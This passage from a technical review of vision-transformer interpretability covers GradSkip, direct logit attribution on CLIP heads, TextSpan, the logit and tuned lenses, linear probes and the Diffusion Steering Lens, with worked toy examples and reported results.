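GradSkip also weights the heads. Half of a head's weight depends on how strongly it attends to patches with large gradients, and heads that score below a quarter of the layer's maximum on this measure get zero for this half. The other half depends on how concentrated the head's attention is, measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Jo and colleagues had already weighted heads by the size of their gradients, but did not consider concentration.

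Buratti and colleagues improved the test score by using only the quarter of heads with the most concentrated attention, which gives the idea some support. But a head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink also has a high Gini coefficient, even if the sink's value vector is close to zero. Weighting by patch vector length could make this worse, because it gives extra weight to background tokens with long vectors.

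The relevance always sums to 1, regardless of the size of the logit, because each row of $\tilde W^b$ sums to 1 and so do the two shares. Most of the remaining choices are heuristic, including the threshold of a quarter and the equal weighting of the two head scores. Buratti and colleagues tuned both settings on the ImageNet validation set, from which they also drew their test images.

The estimated residual share doesn't behave as intended. Buratti and colleagues want a block that leaves its tokens almost unchanged to send most relevance along the residual connection. But if $x^b = x^{b-1}$, the two sums in the formula are equal, so $\beta^b$ is one half, as in standard rollout. An estimate based on the update $x^b - x^{b-1}$ would give zero.

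GradSkip also rescales each layer's gradients to a common size, to reduce the imbalance that Mehri and colleagues described. The rescaling does not change the map, because every later formula divides one quantity based on a layer's gradient by another from the same layer, so the scaling factor cancels. Even if the factor did not cancel, it could not restore the missing total, because multiplying a sum of zero still gives zero.

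The maps are only partly class-specific. GradSkip takes gradients of the chosen logit but uses their absolute values and lengths, so a patch that strongly lowers the cat logit can look as important as one that raises it.

Buratti and colleagues report that GradSkip scored higher on faithfulness in their tests than Chefer and colleagues' method or AttnLRP, and needed about as much computation as AttnLRP. They list leaving out [CLS] as a limitation, because it may discard useful information in standard ViTs. A more basic problem is that the starting formula, as written, divides zero by zero in such models when the classifier reads only [CLS], because the patch tokens after the last block then have zero gradient. Applying the formula to ViT-B/16 requires taking the vectors from before the last attention layer, as with Grad-CAM.

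## Splitting a class score into contributions

Relevance propagation needs a rule at every layer for dividing the logit among that layer's inputs. At the output of a ViT, most of the division follows from the architecture. The final [CLS] vector is a sum of vectors, and the classifier computes each class's logit by taking the dot product of that sum with the class's row of weights, so each vector adds its own amount to the logit. Researchers call this amount the vector's direct contribution, and the calculation direct logit attribution.

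### The terms of the sum

Without the final normalisation, the logit of class $k$ in ViT-B/16 would be

$$\text{logit}_k = w_k\cdot x^0_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{b=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} w_k\cdot a^{b,h}_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{b=1}^{12} w_k\cdot m^b_{\text{cls}} + \text{constants}.$$

The class score has one term for each of the 157 vectors in the sum, which are the starting embedding, the 144 head outputs and the 12 MLP outputs. The constants are the learned offsets of the 12 attention layers and the classifier's bias $b_k$.

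The final normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ and applies the learned gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. Subtracting the mean causes no difficulty, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and each term can lose its own. The division does, because $s$ depends on all the terms together. The usual solution is to run the model on the photograph, record $s$ and treat it as a constant, as LibraGrad does for gradients. A component that writes the vector $c$, whose entries have mean $\bar c$, then contributes

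$$D_k(c) = \frac{1}{s}\; w_k\cdot\big(\gamma\odot(c-\bar c)\big), \qquad \text{logit}_k = \sum_c D_k(c) + w_k\cdot\beta + b_k ,$$

where the sum includes the attention layers' offsets. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, also freeze the mean and divide it equally among the terms. The total is the same, but a head whose output has an unusually large mean gets a different contribution, so two implementations can disagree about a single head.

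For this photograph, the contributions add up exactly. Treating a contribution as the effect of removing the component is an approximation, because removing it would also change $s$. In the normalised toy model, the cat logit of 0.96 splits into 0.84 from the face and 0.12 from the sky. Without the face's contribution, the vector would be (0.14, 0.14), with a length of 0.20, and normalising it would give a cat logit of 0.71, not the 0.12 that the split suggests.

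Freezing the scale also hides components that affect every class at once. Suppose another head wrote a 2 into a third coordinate that neither class row uses. Its direct contribution to both logits would be zero, but it would increase the vector's length from 1.19 to 2.33, which would lower the cat logit from 0.96 to 0.49.

### Why differences are easier to interpret

A contribution to a single logit may have no effect on the prediction. The softmax ignores any amount that all the logits share, so a head that adds 3 to each of the 1,000 classes changes nothing. The difference between two logits does have a direct meaning, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes, because it equals the difference between the two log-probabilities:

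$$\text{logit}_i-\text{logit}_j = \log P(i)-\log P(j).$$

Single-logit contributions also depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. Adding the same vector to all 1,000 rows of the classifier would leave every probability unchanged, but it would change how much each head contributes to the "cat" logit. Each head's contribution to the difference between the "cat" and "dog" logits would stay the same.

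Replacing $w_k$ in the formula with $w_{\text{cat}}-w_{\text{dog}}$ gives the contributions to the difference between the cat and dog logits. In the normalised toy model, this difference is 0.67, all of it from the face. Removing the face's contribution reduces the difference to zero, as calculated with the scale frozen, although the same calculation was far off for the cat logit alone.

The second class determines what the contributions explain. A head that responds to fur may contribute a lot to "cat" minus "banana" and nothing to "cat" minus "dog". In an ImageNet classifier, Joseph found that the scores for tabby cat and collie began to separate from the score for banana at the eighth layer. This result concerns how the model distinguishes animals from fruit, and it gives little information about how the model distinguishes the two animals from each other.

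Groups of answers can replace single classes. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a shape-completing model by comparing answers that make the shape convex with answers that make it concave. A component with a positive contribution favours the convex completion.

### A map of contributions by patch

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so its contribution divides further among the tokens it attends to. With $\tilde w_k$ for $\gamma\odot w_k$ minus the mean of its own entries, token $j$ contributes the following through head $h$ of block $b$:

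$$D^{b,h}_{j,k} = \frac{1}{s}\,A^{b,h}_{\text{cls},j}\;\tilde w_k\cdot\big(W^{b,h}_O v^{b,h}_j\big), \qquad M_{j,k} = \sum_{b=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} D^{b,h}_{j,k}.$$

For one class, ViT-B/16 has 28,368 of these numbers (144 heads × 197 tokens). Summing over the heads and blocks leaves one number per token, and the 196 that belong to patches form a heatmap. The heatmap values do not add up to the logit because they omit the starting embedding, the constants, the contribution from [CLS] attending to itself and the MLPs' direct contributions, none of which belongs to a patch.

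In the toy model without normalisation, this map, an attention map and a gradient map each look different.

| Map | Face, for "cat" | Sky, for "cat" | Face, for "dog" | Sky, for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Gradient with respect to the attention weight | 5.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Direct contribution | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The gradient gives the effect on the logit of one more unit of attention to a patch, however little attention the patch received. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight gives the amount the patch's token added to the logit. Unlike the scores from Chefer and colleagues' method, this amount is always negative when a token lowers the logit.

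In a full network, that product no longer equals the direct contribution, which covers only the path directly along the [CLS] residual stream. The direct contribution also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses the fact that more attention to one patch leaves less for the others.

### Describing the heads of CLIP in words

The best-known use of this decomposition is on CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It classifies a photograph by encoding a sentence such as "An image of a cat" for every class and picking the sentence whose vector is most similar to the image's. The text vector serves as the class row $w_k$. Gandelsman and colleagues split the image vector of three CLIP models by layer, head and token.

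They first used mean-ablation to measure which direct contributions mattered, replacing a component's contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images. This keeps what the component adds to every image and removes only what varies between images. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points. Replacing those of the attention layers made little difference until the last four layers were included, when accuracy collapsed.

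| CLIP model | ImageNet accuracy | With the MLPs' contributions averaged |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 76.3% |

These percentages measure how much accuracy depends on a contribution, not the contribution's share of a logit. If an MLP added 5 to the same logit for every photograph, its contribution would be large, but mean-ablating it would not change accuracy.

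Each head's contribution lies in the space that images and text share, so sentences can describe it. The TextSpan algorithm starts with one head's outputs on many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of which ChatGPT wrote. It takes the dot product of every sentence with every output and picks the sentence whose dot products vary most across images. It then removes that sentence's direction from the outputs and the remaining sentences and repeats the search, so that each new sentence accounts for variation that the earlier ones missed.

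For some heads of ViT-L/14, the first few sentences have an obvious theme. One head's list begins with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, and the lists for other heads contain colours, numbers of objects, letters or places. Some heads have no clear theme. The list for head 10 of layer 20 is a bowl, a bottle, "Nostalgic pathways", a laptop and "Reflective ocean view". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may lack a coherent role, that the pool may lack the right sentence, or that several heads may have a role only in combination.

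To check how much the descriptions capture, they kept only the part of each late head's output that lay along the directions of its 60 chosen sentences and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model, so the sentences span most of the information used for classification. This doesn't show that the first five sentences on a list summarize the head well.

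### Removing heads tied to a misleading cue

A stronger test of the descriptions is to use them to choose which heads to alter. The Waterbirds dataset contains composite photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Models tend to misclassify a water bird on land because they rely on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads by hand from their descriptions, averaged the contributions of those that responded to location, and measured accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. For comparison, they did the same with ten random heads and took the best of five attempts.

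| Accuracy in the worst combination | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads intact | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |

Removing the location heads produced a larger gain than removing random heads in all three models, which supports the labels. The size of the gain is less conclusive, because removing random heads in ViT-B/16 achieved more than half of it, and the largest model improved by only six points.

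Later work applies the same decomposition to other unwanted cues. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) replaces the manual labelling with a contrastive procedure for finding the heads, and *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) audits the 384 heads of a CLIP ViT-L/14.

*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) describes heads with pictures instead of sentences. To make each picture, the researchers amplify one head's output, hold all later components at the values they have for an image of random noise, and pass the result to an image generator. For photographs with a flower pasted onto them, they removed the heads whose pictures showed the flower. This moved the model's output back towards its output for the original photograph, and moved it further than removing other heads did. The researchers list as a limitation that the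 generator can add details that were not in the head's output.

### How well the patch maps match objects

Gandelsman and colleagues also summed the contributions by patch and compared the heatmaps with hand-drawn object outlines on 4,276 ImageNet images. The overlap was 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for Chefer and colleagues' method, 44.5% for Grad-CAM and 43.8% for raw attention.

Before the comparison, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, they subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes from each map. This amounts to taking the logit difference between a class and the average class, and it removes whatever a patch adds to every class. The same step would reduce a raw attention map to zero, because that map is identical for all classes.

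*TraceCLIP* (2026) keeps each patch's contributions as vectors instead of reducing them to one score. It sums these vectors over the heads of a layer and compares the result directly with text to describe what [CLS] received from each position.

### Classifiers trained on labels

The results on CLIP may not apply to a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends the method to the supervised classifiers DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, and to DINO and DINOv2. Its program traces the model's calculation backwards from the output and splits every linear step into its terms, so it doesn't need a new derivation for each architecture.

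Balasubramanian and colleagues then replaced each layer's direct contribution with its average, one layer at a time, starting from the last. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy fell to zero after a few layers. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been replaced. They conclude that these four models hold useful information redundantly across layers. One of the four, DINO, learned without labels but behaved like the supervised models, so the training images may matter more than the labels. In all six models, the first few layers contributed little directly.

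Heads outside CLIP do not write into a space shared with text. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore train a linear map $f_i$ for each component so that the translated contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \big\|f_i^{\top}f_i - I\big\|_F .$$

The first term rewards agreement in direction with CLIP's vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation, so that the maps do not inflate one component or feature relative to another.

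A supervised classifier's class rows are already labelled directions in the model's own space, so they can be used to check this translation. For one component of DeiT, TextSpan applied to these rows gave "wardrobe", "medicine cabinet", "window shade", "desk" and other indoor classes. After translation into CLIP's space, the list for the same component still included "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen", but also "snorkel", "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier". Averaged over all components, 18.5% of the top ten descriptions matched exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared a single map. For an ImageNet classifier, the class rows are therefore the safer source of descriptions, though they cover only the 1,000 classes, not properties such as colour or texture.

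The translated descriptions were still good enough to select components for removal. Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged out ten components that responded to location but not to birds. In DeiT, accuracy on water birds in front of land rose from 73.3% to 81.5%, while accuracy on water birds in front of water fell from 98.5% to 97.1%. CLIP's accuracy on water birds in front of water fell further, from 92.0% to 81.4%. DeiT's patch maps correctly classified 77.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 73.1% for the method of Chefer and colleagues and 65.3% for Grad-CAM.

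The finding that MLPs contribute almost nothing directly may also be specific to CLIP. Vilas and colleagues measured how closely the directions that each layer can write in several supervised ViTs match the rows of the class matrix. In late blocks, the MLPs' best matches were closer than those of the attention layers, except in the model that averages its patch tokens. This comparison uses only the weights, so it doesn't measure how much an MLP adds to the logit for a given photograph.

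*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies this kind of split outside vision, to the logit difference of small transformers that classify elliptic curves (equations studied in number theory) and also read the answer from [CLS]. Across 50 trained models, the last MLP's average contribution was 7.5 times as large as that of an individual head. All the heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance of the logits. The inputs with the most influence on the answer were not those that received the most attention.

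### Where direct contributions mislead

A component can be important even if its direct contribution is small. For example, an early MLP that detects fur in a patch token writes nothing to [CLS]. A head in a later block moves the information there, and the decomposition assigns the whole contribution to that head. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed the output of MLP neurons through the later attention layers. In a 12-layer CLIP model, the direct contributions of the MLPs were nearly constant. But replacing what the layer 9 neurons sent through later heads with its mean reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Tracing such effects in general requires intervening on the running model.

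Contributions can also cancel. If one head adds 6 to the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores and another subtracts 5, their sum is 1, and the first head accounts for 600% of it. A ranking by size would put both heads at the top, although their combined effect is small. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* describes two heads that consistently lowered the score of the correct answer. A head's share of a logit is therefore ambiguous unless the report specifies whether it is a share of the signed sum, the absolute values or the variance between images.

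The patch map has a further weakness, because it assigns contributions to tokens and not to pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) derives the same sum over patches and points out that its terms are local only if the tokens hold purely local information. In the two-layer toy model, the sky token took 80% of its content from the face. Mixing the value vectors in the same proportions would turn the sky's into

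$$0.8\,(5,1) + 0.2\,(0.2,0.2) = (4.04,\ 0.84),$$

and with an attention weight of 0.7 it would contribute 2.83 to the cat logit, almost three times as much as the face token. The map would show a bright sky, although 2.80 of the 2.83 came from the face. Tracing the content back would require the earlier layers' attention and value vectors, which the direct contribution does not use.

Models differ in how closely a token's content matches its own patch. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied the classifier directly to the patch tokens near the end of many ViTs. In ViT-B/16, tokens on the object had a higher average score for the correct class than background tokens in 98.4% of images. In DeiT-S/16, which also classifies accurately, this was true of only 1.4%. A contribution map passes the tokens through each head's value and output matrices, so it does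 not necessarily score the background above the object in the same models. But a token's position alone does not establish which part of the photograph its contribution came from.

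## Reading class predictions from intermediate layers

Schaffer and colleagues scored patch tokens by applying the classifier to them directly, a technique called the logit lens. It works on any token after any block because all the token vectors have the same width and belong to the same residual stream. The writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for GPT-2, a text model, and Vilas and colleagues adapted it to image classifiers.

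### How the logit lens works

For token $i$ after block $b$, the lens uses the model's own final normalisation and class matrix to compute a logit for every class $k$, then ranks the classes:

$$\ell^{\,b}_{i,k} = w_k\cdot\text{LN}(x_i^{b}) + \text{bias}_k .$$

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and classification head to [CLS] after a chosen block. At the last block, this gives the model's actual logits. At an earlier block, it gives the logits the model would produce if every later layer added zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The lens therefore gives a running total of the direct contributions so far, with the normalisation recalculated at each block.

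Suppose [CLS] in a three-block version of the toy model is (0.2, 0.5) after block 1, (0.8, 0.6) after block 2 and (1.14, 0.34) after block 3. The lens would rank "dog" first after block 1 and "cat" first after blocks 2 and 3.

Vilas and colleagues omit the normalisation from the formula. The normalisation's learned gain and offset can change the order of the classes, so implementations with and without it may give different predictions for the same token.

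### Ranking the correct class

To compare tokens, Vilas and colleagues define a class identifiability score. If $n$ classes have a higher logit than the correct one, and there are $|C|$ classes in total, the score is

$$r = 1-\frac{n}{|C|} .$$

Suppose a patch in a photograph of a tabby cat gives 6.1 for "tiger cat", 5.8 for "Egyptian cat", 5.5 for "lynx" and 5.2 for "tabby cat", with all other classes lower. Three of the 1,000 classes rank above the correct one, so the score is 1 − 3/1000 = 0.997. A score of 1 means the correct class ranks first, and a random order would average about 0.5. Even a token with a score of 0.95 ranks 50 wrong classes above the correct one.

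The identifiability rate, a stricter measure, is the share of tokens with a score of exactly 1, which would be 0.1% by chance with 1,000 classes. Vilas and colleagues measured it in seven ViTs, using five random validation images from every class of ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with object outlines. The table gives the rate for patch tokens after the last block, the share of images with at least one patch token that ranks the correct class first, and each model's ordinary accuracy.

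| Model | Distinguishing feature | Patch tokens | Images with at least one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Patches of 32 by 32 pixels | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | Better labels in pre-training | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 classes | 90.35% | – | – |
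| Refinement | Extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| GAP | Averages the patch tokens, no [CLS] | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |

For every model with both figures available, more images had at least one patch token that ranked the correct class first than the model classified correctly. Vilas and colleagues conclude that even misclassified images keep information about the correct class in some of their patch tokens. They are probably right, but the comparison favors the patch tokens, because the model makes only one prediction per image, while any one of the many patch tokens can rank the correct class first. The correct class is also often a close runner-up when the model is wrong.

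### Where patch tokens get class information

The average score rose with depth in all seven models, for both [CLS] and patch tokens, though patch tokens varied more. Class scores rose earlier and higher for patches on the object than for patches of the surroundings. This fits Joseph's description of a map of patch-level logits as "an emergent segmentation map". In the deeper blocks, however, both groups of patches had high scores, so the map is a poor guide to where the object is.

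Vilas and colleagues used ViT-B/32 to find out how the surroundings acquire this information. When they set all attention weights between different patches to zero, the identifiability rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is almost exactly chance. Patches therefore need information from one another before the class can be identified from them. Some of the drop may occur because the network was never trained without attention between patches. Cutting the attention between the patches and [CLS] left the rate unchanged, so the patch tokens do not get the class information from [CLS].

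In another experiment they deleted either the object's patches or the surrounding ones from the input, after adding the position embeddings.

| Patch tokens measured | Full image | Other group deleted |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Around the object | 56.24% | 38.68% |

After the object's patches were removed, more than a third of the remaining patches still ranked its class first. Vilas and colleagues think this is because the class rows include typical surroundings, such as water for a boat. Simpler cues may also have helped, since patches at the object's edge may contain some of it and the positions of the missing patches reveal its outline.

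Class information spreads less far in some designs. *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (2024) applies the same measure to SuiT, a ViT whose tokens represent irregular regions of similar pixels instead of squares. In the deeper layers of DeiT, an ordinary ViT, patch tokens identified the class almost as often as [CLS] did. SuiT's superpixel tokens did so less often, although its [CLS] identified the class in earlier layers than DeiT's.

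### What attention layers and MLPs write

The class matrix can also be applied to the model's weights. Each neuron in an MLP has a row in the first weight matrix, which determines the pattern that activates it, and a column in the second, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. Vilas and colleagues call these two vectors a key and a value, following earlier work on text models. They are unrelated to the keys and values of attention. Multiplying a neuron's value by the class matrix gives the classes whose logits the neuron raises.

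In block 11 of ViT-B/32, one neuron's top classes are racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Another neuron promotes three kinds of spider, the harvestman and "spider web". Some lists include a class that doesn't fit the rest. One has strawberry, pineapple, tray and banana, and another, from ViT-B/16, has four small mammals and a catamaran. The researchers found these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such clear themes are.

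The close match between late MLPs and the class rows concerns only the weights. To see which vectors the models use on real images, Vilas and colleagues took the five most active keys for each token and checked whether the correct class was among the top five classes for their values. In early blocks, it was there more often in attention layers than in MLPs. The MLPs peaked in the penultimate blocks, and the attention layers peaked in the last ones, generally at a higher level than the MLPs. They conclude that MLPs write strong class updates late, while attention layers write weaker ones earlier and to more patches.

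A few neurons often determine what a late MLP writes. In the penultimate MLPs, the layer's top class matched the top class of one of its five most active neurons in 50% to 70% of cases. Attention layers combined more vectors, and in most models over 70% of their predictions matched none of the top classes of their five most active vectors. The penultimate MLPs' most active neurons also promoted the correct class more often when the model classified the image correctly. The pooling model followed only the attention-layer pattern.

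Another of their measures is harder to interpret. It is meant to show how often a layer raises the correct class's logit, but the formula compares the logit of the layer's output with the logit of its input. If a token has a cat logit of 5 and a layer adds 3, the total rises to 8 (ignoring normalisation), but this doesn't count as an increase because 3 is less than 5. MLPs scored below chance on this measure outside the penultimate blocks, which may be partly because the logits in the stream were already large.

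### A gradient map for each block

The lens also makes it possible to produce a heatmap for any block without involving the later ones. Vilas and colleagues apply the class matrix to [CLS] after block $b$ and compute the cross-entropy loss for a chosen class $k$, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. They then take the derivative with respect to the attention that [CLS] gives each patch in a head of that block, and reverse the sign:

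$$G^{b,h}_{j,k} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial A^{b,h}_{\text{cls},j}}\Big(-\log P^b_{\text{cls}}(k)\Big) .$$

A patch is bright if more attention to it would make [CLS] point more clearly to the class. In the toy model, "cat" has a probability of 69%, so the face scores 0.31 × (5 − 1) = 1.24 and the sky scores 0.31 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0. Like other gradients, these scores do not measure how much each patch contributed. Comparing them with the actual attention weights shows that the toy model gives 0.7 of its attention to a patch where more attention would not directly help.

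The map is class-specific. When the model mistook an impala for an ibex, Vilas and colleagues made a map for each animal to see which parts of the photograph favoured the wrong answer. Adding the maps over all heads and blocks gives a single map for the whole model.

This combined map did slightly worse than the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf in two tests on ViT-B/32, though it clearly beat a random order. Both tests removed patch tokens in order of importance and averaged the model's accuracy along the way. When the least important tokens were removed first, where higher accuracy is better, the combined map scored 83.63% and the older method 84.54%. When the most important were removed first, where lower is better, the scores were 41.28% and 39.29%. Removing up to 60% of the tokens that the combined map ranked lowest did not reduce accuracy, and sometimes improved it.

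### Tokens that the classifier never reads

Except for the pooling model's figure, the identifiability rates of 60% to 90% are for final patch tokens, which a [CLS] classifier discards. Training did not optimize these vectors to point to the right class. They may do so because all tokens pass through the same matrices, so a layer that moves [CLS] towards a class row also moves patch tokens with similar content towards it.

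Patch tokens affect the prediction before the last attention layer, but [CLS] receives them through that layer's value and output matrices, which the lens skips. If a head's matrices swapped the two coordinates of the toy model, a face token of (5, 1) would reach [CLS] as (1, 5). The lens would label the token "cat", although the token's contribution to [CLS] would support "dog". Schaffer and colleagues' results for DeiT-S/16 suggest that this difference matters in practice.

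*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, warns that the lens shows what information is present in a vector, not what the model uses. Later layers may overwrite a top-ranked answer, and the model may rely on information that never ranks first.

The objection does not apply to the last block of a model that averages its patch tokens. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes how the classifier's weights can score each patch token directly in such a model. If the model normalises before it averages, the image's logit is exactly the mean of the patch logits:

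$$\text{logit}_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{j=1}^{196}\big(w_k\cdot\text{LN}(x^{12}_j)+\text{bias}_k\big) .$$

The map of these logits divides the class score among the tokens. Only the mean logit has to favour the correct class, which may explain why the pooling model had the lowest identifiability rate in the table. Its accuracy was still 84.13%.

### Early layers and the class matrix

If the correct class ranks low in an early block, the token may not contain the class information yet, or it may store it in directions that the class matrix doesn't read. For example, if an early layer wrote evidence for a cat's face in such a direction and a later MLP turned it into a cat logit, the lens wouldn't show that evidence until after the MLP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, makes the same criticism and adds that the lens is correlational, so it doesn't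 establish that a vector caused the final answer.

Belrose and colleagues found that this problem is serious in text models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returned the latest input word instead of a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was systematically biased towards some words until the very end of the network. They also found that the statistical structure of the vectors changes gradually with depth, so a matrix trained for the last layer may decode earlier ones incorrectly.

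The bias is easy to see at the input of a ViT. [CLS] starts from the same vector for every photograph, so the lens gives every photograph the same ranking. That ranking depends on the starting vector and the class matrix, not on the image.

#### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained separately for each layer, so it does not assume that the layers share a basis. Vilas and colleagues trained one for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, using ten labelled images per class. In some of the inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the lens did. Those layers therefore contain class information that the class matrix does not recover, which supports the objection.

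The probes were less useful for finding the patches that the model relies on. When the researchers removed tokens in order of their probe scores, the scores did not significantly predict the effect on accuracy. Vilas and colleagues argue that a probe can pick up features the model doesn't use, whereas the class matrix measures what the classifier responds to. But they compared the probes with their gradient map, not with the lens scores of the patch tokens. The gradient map also reflects how attention to a patch changes [CLS], so the comparison doesn't show that the class matrix alone finds the important patches.

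Probes and the lens can rank models differently. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* reports that ten-example probes on single patch tokens did poorly in the high layers of a ViT trained with [CLS] and well in one trained with pooling. The pooling-trained model in the lens study, however, had the lowest rate. The two studies used models with different training data, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but whether a patch token appears to contain the class depends on the method used to read it.

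*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that in a CLIP ViT-L/14, probes on ordinary patch tokens outperformed probes on [CLS] in the middle layers, and [CLS] probes did better only in the last layers.

#### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens as a compromise between the two approaches. It keeps the model's class matrix but first passes the vector through a learned matrix $T^b$ and offset $t^b$, one pair for each block:

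$$\text{TunedLens}^b(x) = \text{LogitLens}\big(T^b x + t^b\big) .$$

Training brings the tuned lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output, even when that output is wrong, so it doesn't reward the lens for finding the correct label where the model misses it. For ViT-B/16, the tuned lens would need about 591,000 learned parameters per block, compared with 769,000 for a full probe. The reduction is much greater in text models, whose outputs cover 50,000 or more word pieces.

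In text models, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens and was less biased. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens uses the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed them from the running model. The effects on the lens's output and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

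Belrose et al. tested the tuned lens only on text models, though they thought it would probably work elsewhere. It is harder to apply to a ViT that classifies from [CLS], because only [CLS] has its own output to train on, whereas every token in a text generator has one. A tuned lens for patch tokens would have to use the prediction for the whole image as its target, which would reward it for guessing the object from a patch of background.

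*LatentLens* (2026) compares the tuned lens with the logit lens on image tokens inside language models that accept pictures. After training on about 1.15 million of these tokens, the tuned lens did 1.8 percentage points better than the logit lens in one combination of language model and image encoder, and worse in the other three. These tokens differ from those of a plain ViT, but the result gives little reason to expect large gains from the tuned lens on images.

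### When the top classes settle

*Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) argues that the tuned lens can hide how the model reaches its final answer because it matches that answer more closely, and uses the plain logit lens to study when each position in the ranking becomes fixed. In the three-block toy example, "cat" takes first place after block 2 and keeps it, so first place becomes fixed at block 2.

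They ran ViT-L/16 on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, and applied the lens to [CLS]. First place tended to settle before second place, second before third, and so on. To measure this, they counted the pairs of positions that settled in the expected order ($C$) and those that did not ($D$), including ties:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D} .$$

If the first three places settled at layers 16, 19 and 18, two pairs would be in order and one would not, so $\tau$ would be 0.33. The average for ViT-L/16 was 0.149, so about 57% of the pairs in an image were in order. This is a weak tendency, although Lioubashevski and colleagues call it moderate agreement. Random shuffling never matched it, however, and the test is strict because it counts ties as failures.

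They propose that the model works through separate tasks, choosing the top class, then the second, and so on. A simple classifier could tell from the [CLS] vector which of five tasks the model was on with 63.8% accuracy, against 20% by chance. They also copied vectors between pairs of images that had the same final prediction. A vector taken after the top class had settled usually made it settle at once in the other image, while a vector taken earlier almost never did. Part of this contrast follows from the definition of settling, because before that point the final class often isn't ranked first, or soon loses that rank.

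An untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights showed the same order, with a lower $\tau$ of 0.082. Lioubashevski and colleagues infer that the order comes from the architecture. It may also come from ranking itself, without the model switching between tasks. Among 1,000 scores, the gaps near the top tend to be larger than those further down, so small late updates are less likely to change first place than fourth.

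### Pictures instead of class names

A ranking of 1,000 classes can't represent a colour, a texture or an arrangement of objects unless one of the classes corresponds to it. Takatsuki and colleagues therefore developed the Diffusion Steering Lens, which describes attention heads with generated pictures. An earlier technique, the Diffusion Lens, passes an intermediate vector to an image generator. When applied to the residual stream of a 48-block CLIP encoder, it produced pictures that began to resemble the input at around layer 30, but most of its pictures for single heads did not.

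The Diffusion Steering Lens amplifies the difference between the head's output on the photograph, $x$, and its output on random noise, $x^*$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + 100\,(x-x^*) .$$

Factors above 10 gave stable pictures, and smaller ones gave noisy ones.

Removing heads whose pictures resembled the photograph generally changed the encoder's output more than removing other heads did. Removing some of these heads had little effect, which Takatsuki and colleagues attribute to other components compensating for the loss. The evidence comes from eight ImageNet photographs and one model. The method also needs a generator trained to turn the encoder's output into images, which an ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't have.

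### Fine-tuning on blurred and noisy images

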